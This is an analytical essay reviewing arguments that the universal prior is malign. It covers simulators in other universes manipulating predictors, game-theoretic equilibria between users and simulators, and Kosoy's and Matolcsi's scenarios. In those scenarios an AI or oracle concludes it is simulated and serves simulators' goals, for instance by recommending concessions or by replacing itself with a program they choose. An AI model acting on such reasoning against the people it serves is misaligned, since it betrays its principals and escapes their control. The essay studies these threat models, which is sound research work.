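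Xu's last suggestion is meant to weaken the anthropic update itself. Ann could let very precise historical data determine which reference machine she uses. To learn her choice, simulators would have to reproduce that history exactly, which might take too many resources. If they can't tell which version of the prior she uses, no civilisation gets the full advantage of aiming at users of a suitable machine. Xu hopes that all of them would then lose interest in her decision.

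Suppose Ann and similar users each choose one of 2^20 machines in this way. A civilisation that is simple only on Ann's machine can no longer single out the users who chose that machine, so it must spread its messages across about a million times as many people. It loses 20 bits on Ann's data, and nearly all its messages go to people it can't influence. The defence removes the part of the lead that came from knowing the machine, which is 20 to 30 bits by Xu's estimates. That would be enough to cancel a lead of 20 bits but would barely reduce one of several hundred.

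Xu points out that the proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that reproducing a precise history is difficult for simulators in every universe, including universes with far more computing power than the rest. The second is that the civilisations cannot coordinate. If they could, those that are simple on different machines could divide the users among themselves and share the gains.

Randomising need not make Ann's predictions much worse in the long run, because, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes, universal priors for different machines converge as data accumulate. But the similarity between machines limits the protection. If programs for two machines differ in length by at most c bits, switching machines can lengthen the simulators' program by up to c bits and shorten the honest one by up to c bits, so the lead changes by at most 2c bits. With 20-bit translators,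 it changes by at most 40 bits. To remove a lead of 400 bits, Ann would have to include machines with translators at least 200 bits long, and the bound on her prediction errors could grow in proportion to those extra bits.

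## What follows if nobody uses the prior

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu treats the way humans reason as evidence of how civilisations in other universes reason. If humans conclude that the universal prior is malign and refuse to make decisions with it, other civilisations will probably do the same. If nobody uses the prior, simulators who foresee this will not spend resources on influencing it, because there will be no decisions to influence.

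Xu stops there, but we can take the argument further. If nobody is trying to influence the prior, it is safe to use, and because an accurate predictor is valuable, someone should start using it. If enough people reason this way, simulators will again have users to target, and the prior will become dangerous again.

### A game between users and simulators

A small game with invented numbers shows whether this circle reaches a stable outcome. Ann is one of many candidates, meaning people who could use the prior, or a close approximation, for an important decision. If she uses it, she gains 1 if simulators leave her alone and loses 99 if they manipulate her. If she doesn't use it, she neither gains nor loses anything. Simulators lose c when they try to manipulate a candidate and gain G if that candidate uses the prior, where G is larger than c.

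| | Simulators try | Simulators don't try |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses the prior | Ann −99, simulators G − c | Ann 1, simulators 0 |
| Ann doesn't use it | Ann 0, simulators −c | Ann 0, simulators 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If Ann avoids the prior and the simulators don't try to manipulate it, which is where Xu's reasoning ends, Ann would do better by using it. If she uses it, the simulators would do better by trying to manipulate it. If they try, she would do better by avoiding it, and then they would do better by not trying. As in Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random.

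Let h be the share of the weight that manipulated hypotheses hold after Ann conditions on her data, and treat h as the probability that simulators succeed in manipulating her. Her average gain from using the prior is

(1 − h) × 1 − h × 99 = 1 − 100h,

which is zero when h is 1 per cent. If a share u of the candidates use the prior, an attempt gains the simulators u × G − c on average, which is zero when u = c/G. At those two values, nobody on either side can do better by changing.

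If G is a million times c, one candidate in a million uses the prior in equilibrium, and some simulators still try to manipulate it. This looks almost exactly like a world in which nobody uses the prior, so the lack of users on Earth is weak evidence that simulators have lost interest. The few candidates that do use the prior gain nothing on average, because the risk of manipulation exactly offsets the value of good predictions.

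Manipulated hypotheses can hold noticeable weight even if very few simulators try to manipulate the prior. Suppose that if every simulator tried, manipulated hypotheses would have a million times the weight of the honest one. If only a fraction t try, the ratio of manipulated to honest weight is 1,000,000 × t. Manipulated hypotheses hold 1 per cent of the total weight when this ratio is 1 to 99, which requires t to be only about one in a hundred million. If one in a million tried, the rate that Cohen's estimates imply, manipulated hypotheses would hold half of the weight.

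In 2018, one writer doubted that civilisations would put much effort into influencing the prior if they expected nobody to act on it, but supposed that a few might try by mistake. With a million-to-one advantage, a mistake rate of one in a hundred million would be enough to remove a careful user's gain.

If Ann would lose 999,999 to manipulation instead of 99, she can tolerate manipulated hypotheses only up to a millionth of the weight, and the share of simulators who try manipulation falls to about one in a trillion. But the share of candidates who use the prior stays at c/G, because it depends only on what makes an attempt worthwhile for simulators.

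How small c/G might be depends on the prize. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, considers a related attack. A superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI, so that the AI concludes it is probably one of them and acts to suit the superintelligence. The attack would be worthwhile if a comparatively small amount of computing won control of every region of space the AI could ever reach. The superintelligence would prefer to make the AI expect the simulations without running them.

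Such a bluff could work only on someone who reasons about the prior, because a program that never outputs Ann's data gains no weight from a threat to output it. A comment on the Arbital page argues that the bluff would fail even against an AI that reasons about the prior, if the AI understood the superintelligence well enough to see through it. The superintelligence would then run the simulations after all, since simulating an early AI would take very little computing.

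The equilibrium describes expectations that would be consistent with one another, but nothing guarantees that anyone will arrive at them. When ticket inspectors and fare dodgers play games like this, each side learns from experience what the other tends to do. Simulators can at least study the civilisations they simulate, but Ann has no record of how often simulators try. She would have to distinguish one in a hundred million from one in a million by argument alone.

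### Christiano's claim that simulators hold most of the weight

Christiano predicted in 2018 that simulators would keep joining until they held a large majority of the weight. In his argument, they stop joining because they have to share the influence with one another. He doesn't consider that users may leave first. Careful users leave long before simulators have a majority, and in the game simulators hold only 1 per cent of the weight.

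Christiano's result holds again if enough candidates are naive, meaning that they use the prior whatever simulators do. If more than c/G of the candidates are naive, an attempt is worthwhile on average however many other simulators are trying. When G is a million times c, two naive candidates in every million are enough. All the simulators then try, and manipulated hypotheses end up with 99.9999 per cent of the weight. Careful users stay away, but this doesn't deter the simulators.

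Users with little to lose can produce the same result. If Ann gains 99 from an honest prediction and loses 1 from a manipulated one, she should keep using the prior until manipulated hypotheses hold 99 per cent of the weight. Christiano's desperate humanity might be in this position if it would otherwise lose everything. His claim therefore seems right about naive or desperate users, but not about careful users who have other ways to decide.

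### Who is left to deceive

The game assigns the two roles to different people, but nostalgebraist's con men and dupes are in the same position if they all live in computable universes and have discovered Christiano's argument for themselves. nostalgebraist concluded that they would all notice they were better off if nobody manipulated the prior, so nobody would manipulate it.

Whether a civilisation should manipulate the others depends on how closely their choices are correlated. Suppose that each civilisation uses the prior and could also manipulate it, and that manipulating others is worth 50 after subtracting the resources used. Being manipulated turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 99, a difference of 100. Let r be the probability that the others will do whatever a given civilisation does, and suppose that otherwise they refrain. If that civilisation manipulates, it gains 50 and loses 100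 × r on average, so it should refrain if r is more than one half.

A civilisation that follows causal decision theory would ignore r, because its choice has no causal effect on the others. If manipulation were worth more than 100, even perfectly correlated civilisations would still manipulate, since each would gain more as a manipulator than it lost as a victim.

nostalgebraist had another reason to expect restraint if users reason about the prior without running any programs. Such a user considers only what civilisations do as a general rule. A civilisation that breaks the rule gains nothing, because nobody is looking at it in particular. Everyone can work this out, which makes each of them more confident that the others will keep to the rule.

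This removes the incentive for any one civilisation to make an exception, but Ann still has to estimate how common exceptions are. If the advantage is a million to one, she needs to believe that the simulators who are trying have less than a hundred-millionth of the total weight. It is hard to see how general reasoning could justify so much confidence about civilisations nobody has met, some of which may be confused.

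The commenter who had imagined an agent with a module for locating itself agreed that there might be too few naive users to attract simulators. But he thought the reason would be that the designers of powerful agents had foreseen the manipulation and made sure their agents didn't trust the prior blindly.

nostalgebraist replied that there could also be an equilibrium in which everyone relies on the prior without checking it for manipulators. Manipulation takes resources, and a civilisation that expects others to reason as it does would in effect be choosing to become a victim. It therefore refrains, so the others can trust the prior, and it can trust the prior for the same reason. The commenter accepted this.

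Both accounts predict an unmanipulated prior, but they have opposite implications for whether Ann should use it. If simulators refrain only because nobody uses the prior, many people following her example would give simulators a reason to manipulate it. She and everyone else can use the prior safely if simulators refrain because their choices are correlated. This second account needs a stronger assumption, that simulators pass up many easy targets with almost no exceptions.

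### What breaks the symmetry

Xu accepts that the circularity goes away if the inhabitants of some universes don't realise the prior is malign or can't coordinate to avoid it. The commenter who replied to nostalgebraist thought there might be whole worlds of naive users, produced by some process that never teaches them good decision theory. He also thought many humans would be naive in this way, and would obey simulators if they came to believe the simulators would otherwise do terrible things to them.

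But simulators would care only about someone who was able to affect events on a large scale, clever enough to think of the simulators, and not clever enough to ignore a threat. If one candidate in a hundred met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in a million would meet all three. If G is a million times c, simulators break even at exactly that proportion.

Some users may be naive only because they haven't had time to think. On Earth, 52 years passed between Solomonoff's publication of the prior and Christiano's post, and nobody had enough computing power to be in danger. Xu points out that in a universe with vast computing power, people might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovered it. They could rely on it for years before anyone thought of simulators.

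A comment on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* imagines an ordinary universe where an app appears on people's phones that takes a file and instantly returns the next bit according to the shortest program that fits. The commenter suspected that there are simpler universes that have short descriptions even though their inhabitants can consult an oracle like this. Those inhabitants would be users, while civilisations in computable universes could only be simulators. This would restore the division between deceivers and victims that nostalgebraist found missing. Simulators could compute the history of such a universe at least until someone first consulted the oracle.

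Successful manipulation might also create more simulators. Xu suggests that a civilisation that takes control of a user's universe could also influence the prior from there, and then take over more universes. He thinks the effect could be strong or could amount to nothing. It is more likely to amount to nothing if the captured universes are more complex than the simulators' own. If the program for a captured universe is 20 bits longer than the program for the simulators' universe, capturing it increases the simulators' weight by only about a millionth.

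Differences in simplicity break the symmetry even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose one universe has a 100-bit program and another has a 300-bit one on the same reference machine. The inhabitants of the first universe start with 2^200 times the weight of those in the second, so they can threaten the second universe and have little to fear from it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* noted that some users are easier targets for this reason, and that some make themselves even easier targets by choosing a reference machine on which their own universe looks more complex than it needs to.

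Simulators can consider what a user's behaviour reveals when they choose whom to approach. The commenter suggested that a civilisation that queries the prior directly for a design for safe superintelligence may not be very sophisticated.

A civilisation in a very simple universe might refrain because it can't rule out that others live in simpler ones. A civilisation confident that it lived in the simplest universe would not have this reason, but it might still refrain if it chose the policy it would have wanted before learning which universe it was in, as updateless decision theory recommends.

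The one-in-a-hundred-million threshold is a share of weight, not of the number of civilisations, so simplicity also affects what it means for almost everyone to refrain. If the simplest universe with simulators holds nearly all of their weight, one other universe can reach the threshold alone, provided its program is no more than about 26 bits longer. A general agreement to leave the prior alone would fail if the simulators in that one universe ignored it.

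A civilisation old enough to simulate others may already have made the decisions in which it was vulnerable to manipulation. If so, manipulation can't harm it in return, and only a concern for correlated choices would hold it back from manipulating others. This may weaken the support that nostalgebraist seems to get from an argument by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Dai assumes that civilisations which reach the users' stage are fairly likely to become simulators later, which makes the two groups the same civilisations at different times.

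### Rivals who cancel out or bargain

If some simulators do try, they will probably want different things, and their influence might cancel out. Even then, Ann would not get the honest prediction. Suppose the honest hypothesis gives a 95 per cent chance that the next bit is 1, but simulators hold 99.9999 per cent of the weight, split evenly between programs that output a 1 next and programs that output a 0. The prior then gives a 1 a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent, which is useless to Ann even though no simulator has gained anything.

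The simulators' influences may not cancel out anyway. Wei Dai argued that people who expect many simulators to interfere with their world should try to work out the distribution of the changes, since assuming that they cancel out could be a serious mistake. In the comments on Wyeth's post, a critic objected that the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is compatible with any observation, so it can't reveal what the simulators value. Wyeth answered that if there is only one suitable universe, Solomonoff induction will predict the values of the simulators there, and that if there are several, their simulators may share enough values to push in the same direction.

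*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example of such a push. Humans in a territorial dispute with aliens ask a superintelligent predictor whether war or concessions will make them happier. The predictor concludes that the aliens' values are more common across the multiverse than human values, so most simulators would prefer the aliens to gain power. The simulators disagree about many things, but their influences on this decision add up. Matolcsi also identifies an interest that all possible simulators share, which is for users to hand over power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values and then serves it.

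Rivals could also each target only some users. If each of Xu's 100 equally influential universes independently targets a random 1 per cent of users, about 37 per cent of users are targeted by none, 37 per cent by exactly one and 26 per cent by several. Each universe is therefore the only influence on about 0.37 per cent of users.

A universe that broke the arrangement and targeted everyone would be the only influence on 37 per cent of users, a hundred times as many as under the arrangement. Xu expects universes not to do this, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. If the same reasoning led the other 99 to break the arrangement too, no universe would be the only influence on anyone.

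The universes might do better by bargaining. Xu mentions acausal trade, in which parties can't communicate, but each does its part because it predicts that the others will do theirs only if it does. The universes could then push together for an outcome they all find acceptable. Suppose that two equally powerful rivals each value their own favourite outcome at 1 and the other's at 0. If they fight over a decision and each wins half the time, each averages 0.5, so both should prefer a compromise that each values at 0.7, if one exists.

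Christiano expected simulators to make such an agreement and use their influence to promote compromise values, though he recognised that few people shared his confidence. Wyeth doubts that computable civilisations could reason about one another well enough to coordinate. That doubt applies fully here, because each party has to predict whether the others will keep the agreement.

A bargain could make manipulation less harmful to its victims. Xu suggests that if desperate humans used the prior to construct a utility function, the result might contain some fraction of human values. He doesn't say where that fraction would come from, but human-like civilisations in other universes might be parties to the bargain.

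Simulators who could coordinate would also have a reason to make fewer attempts. In the game's equilibrium, they gain nothing on average because careful users are so rare. If they agreed to limit their attempts so that manipulated hypotheses held only 0.9 per cent of the weight, Ann and every other careful candidate would each gain 0.1 on average by using the prior, so they would all use it. Each attempt would then reach a user and gain the simulators G − c.

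The prior would be in general use and slightly manipulated, and simulators would take nearly all of its value. But every simulator would be tempted to try to manipulate it more often. With a million-to-one advantage, if one more simulator in a billion did so, the share would reach 1 per cent and careful users would have no reason to keep using it.

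## Whether reasoning about simulators can replace use of the prior

So far, the simulators' targets have all been people like Ann, who compute the universal prior, approximate it, or ask themselves what it would predict. In an early comment on Christiano's argument, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that this understates the problem, which she thought would arise in most realistic AI designs, not just in unusual ones that depend on the prior. An AI has to predict a world far more complicated than itself, so it can't compute that world in full and has to reason in general terms, much as Ann does when she thinks about short programs without running them.

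Suppose an AI finds good reason to believe that an alien superintelligence, which Kosoy calls Mu, has strong incentives to simulate it. Kosoy argued that the AI should then conclude that it is probably inside Mu's simulation and decide accordingly, and that a reasonably rational human should do the same. Nobody in this example chooses a reference machine or adds up the weights of programs. Christiano agreed that, for the time being, the problem would probably defeat any attempt to analyse an AI formally. He thought he and Kosoy might disagree about how severe the problem was and whether a deeper understanding would make it go away.

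Mu still needs a reason to run the simulation. If the reason is influence, Mu must expect some agents outside its simulations to reason this way and act on the conclusion. Kosoy's version therefore still requires targets, but they no longer have to use the universal prior. A target can be anyone who would change an important decision if she came to believe she was simulated.

### The Holy One

Kosoy made the case at length in a review of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu treats the prior as a strange way to reason, and Kosoy thinks Xu is blaming the wrong thing. To explain why, she tells a story in which you wake up without memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards have spent thirty years on a spell to summon you, their Holy One, because creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world. The spell makes you badly want to help whoever summoned you.

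You soon understand this world's physics better than anyone in it, but you can't explain why you are the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Because you are a Cartesian agent, your theory has to account for what you in particular observe. You therefore develop "metacosmology", Kosoy's word for the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. You learn that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. Being in such a simulation does little to explain the laws of this world, but it explains very well why you are the Holy One. You conclude that the simulators are your real summoners, and you start doing what they want.

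Kosoy draws three conditions from the story:

- The agent favours simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are Cartesian, meaning that they refer directly to its own actions and observations.
- It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

She thinks any powerful agent has to favour simple explanations, so the danger extends to speed priors and neural networks. Relying on an agent's inability to work out metacosmology would be risky, because the protection would disappear as agents became more capable. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to get rid of Cartesian hypotheses.

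Kosoy doesn't offer a proof. An agent in this position reasons about universes it could never run, so a formal version would need a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses never include the exact truth. Solomonoff induction avoids the difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power. In her view, this creates the illusion that Solomonoff induction itself is at fault.

### Bridge rules

A complete theory of how every particle in the wizards' world moves isn't enough to predict what the Holy One sees next. A Cartesian agent also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world its observations arise and how physical events there turn into observations. In the earlier example of Ann's camera, the bridge rule took up 700 of the honest program's 1,000 bits.

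The simulators' program also has a bridge rule, which is its output channel. In Kosoy's account, this rule can be much shorter, because the simulators choose where to put the observations and have already picked out someone whose decisions matter.

The advantage depends on who is doing the reasoning. A milkmaid who used the same argument would have much less cause to think she was simulated, since simulators have little use for her decisions. So she and the Holy One could agree on every fact about their world and still disagree about whether it was simulated.

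An agent without bridge rules would compare theories of the world as a whole and not ask why it was the Holy One. Kosoy asked Christiano what the simulators' hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules would take away one of the simulators' advantages, but he thought they would still gain an advantage by aiming at influential decisions.

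Some changes to an agent leave the bridge rule in place. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies a version of AIXI that treats its whole history of actions and observations as drawn from the universal prior, and so predicts both. This agent's hypotheses are still about one agent's history, so it is Cartesian by Kosoy's definition.

A more thorough change would be to use a naturalized inductor, which assumes that something in the world is computing it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how aliens could attack one. They guess what data the humans' inductor has seen, build inductors of the same kind, and give them those data. They then add whatever bits would let them take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted those bits. The humans' inductor can't tell whether it is the original or one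 of the aliens' copies. Without bridge rules, the aliens' success might therefore depend on the number of copies instead of the length of programs.

### Counting simulations

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi makes his whole argument in terms of such numbers. In the earlier territorial dispute example, the humans ask their predictor, which he calls an oracle, how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation, because the humans would almost certainly win.

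The oracle reasons that a short simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little compute. A civilisation that wanted to influence such decisions could run millions of these simulations for every real oracle, so this oracle is probably in one. Since most simulators would favour the aliens, it expects them to show it a satisfied president if it recommends concessions and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. The oracle honestly reports what it expects to observe, and the humans give in.

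The oracle doesn't need to know much about the simulators, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a real president would approve of war with a probability of 90 per cent and of concessions with a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose also that 999 out of every 1,000 oracles in this position are simulated, and that 60 per cent of the simulators reward concessions while 40 per cent reward war. The probabilities of approval are then

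war: 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.4 ≈ 0.40

concessions: 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.6 ≈ 0.60

With so many simulated oracles, the advice would favour concessions even if only 50.04 per cent of simulators rewarded them. If fewer than about 78 per cent of the oracles were simulated, the 60–40 split would not change the advice.

Matolcsi replaces the assumption that someone uses the universal prior to make decisions with two others. He assumes that civilisations run many simulations of agents at decisive moments, and that someone bases decisions on a probability that takes those simulations into account. He thinks it then no longer matters whether a tiny Turing machine could produce life, or how anyone could use an uncomputable prior. The simulators could live in a universe like ours, and the oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what else exists.

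The prior becomes relevant again if the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so their ratio is undefined until someone decides how much each one counts. One could give a moment more weight the shorter the description needed to specify its universe and its place there, which Matolcsi takes to be what the Solomonoff prior does. Simulators would then benefit from living in a simple universe, and a single simulation in an easily described place might be enough.

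*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) argues that very few civilisations would have to take part. Only a minute share of a universe's usable energy goes to biological minds living in the millennium when their species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Matolcsi thinks that even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating such minds, the simulated minds would still vastly outweigh the real ones.

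A rough calculation supports Matolcsi. Eight billion human brains use about 160 billion watts. Over a thousand years, that is about 4 × 10^(−23) of the energy the Sun emits in ten billion years. His two factors of one billionth multiply to 10^(−18), about 25,000 times as much. This assumes that the civilisation captures most of its stars' energy and that a simulated mind needs no more energy than a brain.

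However, the oracle's advice doesn't go wrong just because there are many simulations. People who discuss the simulation hypothesis also suggest motives such as curiosity about aliens, entertainment and altruism. Simulators with those motives might let the president react as a real one would. If 99 per cent of simulations were like this, the oracle in the example above would go back to recommending war. The argument still needs simulators who expect to influence someone, so the circular dependence between users and simulators remains, though the group of possible users is wider.

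### Believing it and acting on it

Matolcsi thinks the humans made two mistakes. One was relying on an oracle whose probabilities differ from their own. In his story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens complains that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but if only the oracle is simulated, the farmer is just a few words it has observed.

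The more serious mistake was to ask for a probability at all. The decision settles the fate of many planets if the humans are in the real world, but very little if they are in a short simulation. If it matters a million times as much in the real world, the one real oracle in the earlier example counts for about a thousand times as much as the 999 simulated ones together, so the humans should go to war.

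Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing the post, he thought there was a decent chance that he was in a short simulation and would see a message of thanks in the sky when he finished. He would still have turned down a $100 bet that the message would appear, because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. So a person can believe they are probably in a simulation and still make nearly all the same decisions as someone who doesn't.

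### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was simply correct reasoning. If it gave serious weight to our being in a simulation, then so should we, and it made no sense to call this an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he partly gave up this view after talking to Kosoy, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others at a conference. People know that whatever reasons about our universe is part of it, so they aren't surprised that their observations come from an eye or a camera. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it allows for observations that might have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Wyeth came to see this as a mistake in the prior that simulators might be able to exploit.

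He takes the comparison of description lengths from Wei Dai, who had replied to an earlier post of his. Dai assumes for simplicity that the user's universe, Predictoria, and the simulators' universe, Adversaria, have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. The civilisation in Adversaria has spread through its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each is a physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The lengths of the two shortest programs are then

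the real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

one reconstruction: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the reconstruction | …)

Here K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b, and the dots stand for what the program has already described. The second line omits the simulators' technology and plans because these develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. Dai concludes that each reconstruction has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, and that a trillion of them therefore far outweigh it.

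Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. It might not, because picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 extra bits. If a program needs g bits to find the simulations as a group and 40 more to choose one, each copy has a weight of 2^(−g−40). All 2^40 copies together then have a weight of 2^(−g), the same as a single simulation that takes g bits to find. Dai's conclusion requires each reconstruction to be about as easy to find as the original planet, no matter how many reconstructions there are.

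According to Wyeth, the answer depends on whether describing Adversaria's physics takes more bits than pointing to one particular predictor in Predictoria. The simulators don't have to specify most of that pointer, because they care only about decision makers. But he argues that this can't save them many bits. If Adversaria's laws fill a universe with intelligent life, a program that contains those laws needs few extra bits to define intelligence. It could then point directly to the user, much like Cohen's direct search.

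This could greatly reduce the simulators' 542-bit lead in the earlier example of Ann's camera. Suppose that 50 extra bits turn the 128-bit program for the simulators' universe into a rule for finding data that feed into important decisions. The honest program is then 498 bits long, including 300 for Ann's physics and 20 to choose her decision. The simulators' program takes 458 bits, a lead of only 40. Wyeth doesn't estimate how many bits the definition would take, and the result depends almost entirely on that number.

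The simulators' hypothesis must also specify when they intervene. Wyeth points out that easily described moments become rarer over time, because only about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, however long history lasts. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth accepts, though, that fear of Adversaria could influence its people for many years, especially around important events. Dai adds that simulators can stop a simulation once they have intervened and start again from an untouched copy, so he thinks their hypothesis need not lose weight as Predictoria keeps seeing nothing unusual.

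Wyeth's list of requirements for Adversaria and Predictoria is shorter if the target only reasons about simulators. Matolcsi's simulators don't have to live in a simple universe or evolve early in its history, though most of the other requirements remain.

But someone who reasons about simulators in other universes must believe that those universes might exist. Solomonoff induction doesn't require this belief, because a simulated civilisation is part of another program that fits the data. In a separate discussion, Wyeth thought there was about a one in three chance that our universe belongs to a vast mathematical multiverse or is a computation that runs every program. He thought a superintelligence would probably see that taking this idea seriously was a mistake. The other participant didn't see how even a superintelligence could rule it out, since such hypotheses seem consistent and fairly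 simple.

Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to one a mind-body dualist might make for God. It would be surprising to find oneself a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and took a personal interest in one's existence. It would then be wise to find out what the creator wants. Wyeth had thought Solomonoff induction would favour a simpler explanation. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people do, because it really would assign a low probability to being inside a robot. He still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

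### Whether anyone would obey

The Holy One wants above all to help its summoner, and few people have a motive like that. A commenter on Kosoy's review thought a human in the same position would come to want several things, such as helping the chief wizard, helping the summoner and saving the world. The commenter thought that if these goals conflicted, the human would usually act on the concrete one. The commenter was confident that no argument from metacosmology could lead them to stab their family.

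Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators would send the family to hell without the stabbing, but would revive them and send them to heaven after it. People already let surgeons cut them open for their own good, and some do strange things because they believe a god demands it. The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such argument, because one can always doubt whether metacosmology is the right thing to think about. Kosoy thought this was only because nobody knows any metacosmology yet. She suggested people would feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain.

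The commenter also asked why a smart AI would believe in the simulators if Kosoy, after studying the subject, would not. She answered mainly that the argument depends on the point of view of whoever is considering it, as it does for the Holy One and the milkmaid. An AI that makes decisions for a whole civilisation has more reason to think it is simulated than the people it serves have to think they are, so their scepticism is weak evidence about what it would conclude.

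The critic who told Wyeth that no observation can reveal what simulators value made the same objection to Matolcsi. The critic added that running simulations doesn't reveal their values either, because computing power is useful for almost any goal. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power could still learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, perhaps by running simulations of its own.

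The objection seems right about what we can learn from observation. But metacosmology starts from what kinds of life tend to evolve, and some values may be more common than others. In the oracle example, a split of 50.04 to 49.96 was enough. It is harder for the oracle to know which side has the 50.04, because a small error in its reasoning would reverse the answer.

Other commenters doubted that any useful AI would reason this way. They argued that an agent that took such possibilities seriously would give five dollars to anyone who promised it infinite wealth outside the simulation, so developers would train the habit out of it. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce an oracle like his, and called the subject mostly a fun thought experiment. Still, his oracle reaches its conclusion by itself, without anyone making it an offer, and an AI that has learned to ignore strangers' promises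 might not ignore a conclusion of its own.

Christiano, too, thinks the malignness of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argues that a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power very badly, because it could have used the same power to be that smart. Designers have good reason to avoid this whether or not the hypothesis is malign, and deleting the malign hypotheses would only make the system less capable still. Kosoy objected that an AI can reason about simulators without running them, which wastes no computing power. Christiano agreed that this was better but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world. He thought an AI should directly learn whatever those other minds had learned.

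This seems a good reason to expect well-designed systems to spend little time on simulators, but it is weaker if there is good evidence for simulators. Kosoy asked whether it would be completely rational for an AI to reason about simulators if a physical constant turned out to have a value that simulators prefer.

The agents still exposed are those that can work out roughly what simulators want and that act on predictions of their own future observations. Matolcsi's oracle is one, because its owners do whatever it expects their president to approve of. A person is much safer if she weighs each possibility by how much her decision would matter in it, provided she already knows what she cares about.

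An AI that has to learn its goals may not have that protection. Kosoy imagined one that infers what humans want from their behavior. Mu could lead it to believe that it was watching "mumans", which look exactly like humans but want whatever Mu wants. The AI would then serve Mu's goals while believing they were the goals it was built to learn.

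## How decision theories respond

Suppose Ann concludes she is 99.9 per cent likely to be living in a simulation. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) argues that if you learn that someone has made a duplicate of you, in a state of mind you couldn't tell from your own, you should think yourself as likely to be the duplicate as the original. Ann could reach her number by the same principle if 999 out of every 1,000 people in her state of mind live in simulations. Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) objects that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to lead to incoherent views in paradoxical cases. If Ann can't find a fault in the number, she still has to decide what to do.

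### Stakes and payments

The simulators want Ann to hand her planet's industry over to an AI that serves them. If she complies and is in a simulation, she gains 1 unit of whatever she values, because the simulators will make the last few minutes pleasant. If she complies and isn't in a simulation, she loses a million units. If she is 99.9 per cent sure that she is in a simulation, her average gain from complying is about 1 unit (0.999 × 1) and her average loss is 1,000 units (0.001 × 1,000,000), so she should refuse. She should comply only if she is more than 99.9999 per cent sure.

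Kosoy pointed out early on that this requires only ordinary expected-value reasoning, as long as much less depends on the decision inside the simulation than outside it.

The simulators can respond by paying more. If they give every simulated Ann who complies 2,000 units, her average gain is 1,998 units against the same loss of 1,000. A causal decision theorist then complies, because her choice can't change whether she is in a simulation, but complying causes the payment if she is. Any payment above 1,001 units would be enough.

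Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether causal decision theorists are vulnerable. One thought they were fairly safe, because they care only about the universe they believe they are in and won't trade with other universes. Another imagined aliens who provably promise to run trillions of simulations of such an agent and to reward her for doing what they want. If she works out that 99.9 per cent of her copies are in those simulations, complying is the right choice under causal decision theory. The second commenter seems right, because civilisations in other universes can influence a causal decision theorist even though she doesn't try to influence them.

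The first commenter replied that she would learn her mistake when the reward failed to arrive. She thought a threat might stay credible for longer, since she would see the punishment only if she disobeyed. But a single decision may be enough to do the damage. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes simulators who lead an AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they chose, and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the real AI could notice that nothing wonderful has happened, the other program is in charge. Kosoy adds that restricting the AI to forecasting wouldn't help, because the simulators would supply whichever forecast led people to do something irreversible.

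Honest payments are expensive, though. With 999 simulated Anns for every real one, paying each simulated Ann 2,000 units takes 1,998,000 units, and the simulators win a planet that was worth a million units to Ann. If she counts every copy equally, she complies only when the payments add up to more than she loses. Simulators can then profit only if they want her planet more than she does, or if the payments cost them less than they are worth to her.

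Matolcsi is willing to accept such offers. If simulators create someone in a tiny simulation, he thinks she should ignore it. If the simulation is large, or the simulators promise her something outside it, he thinks the deal is fair and should influence her decision.

### Weighing policies across worlds

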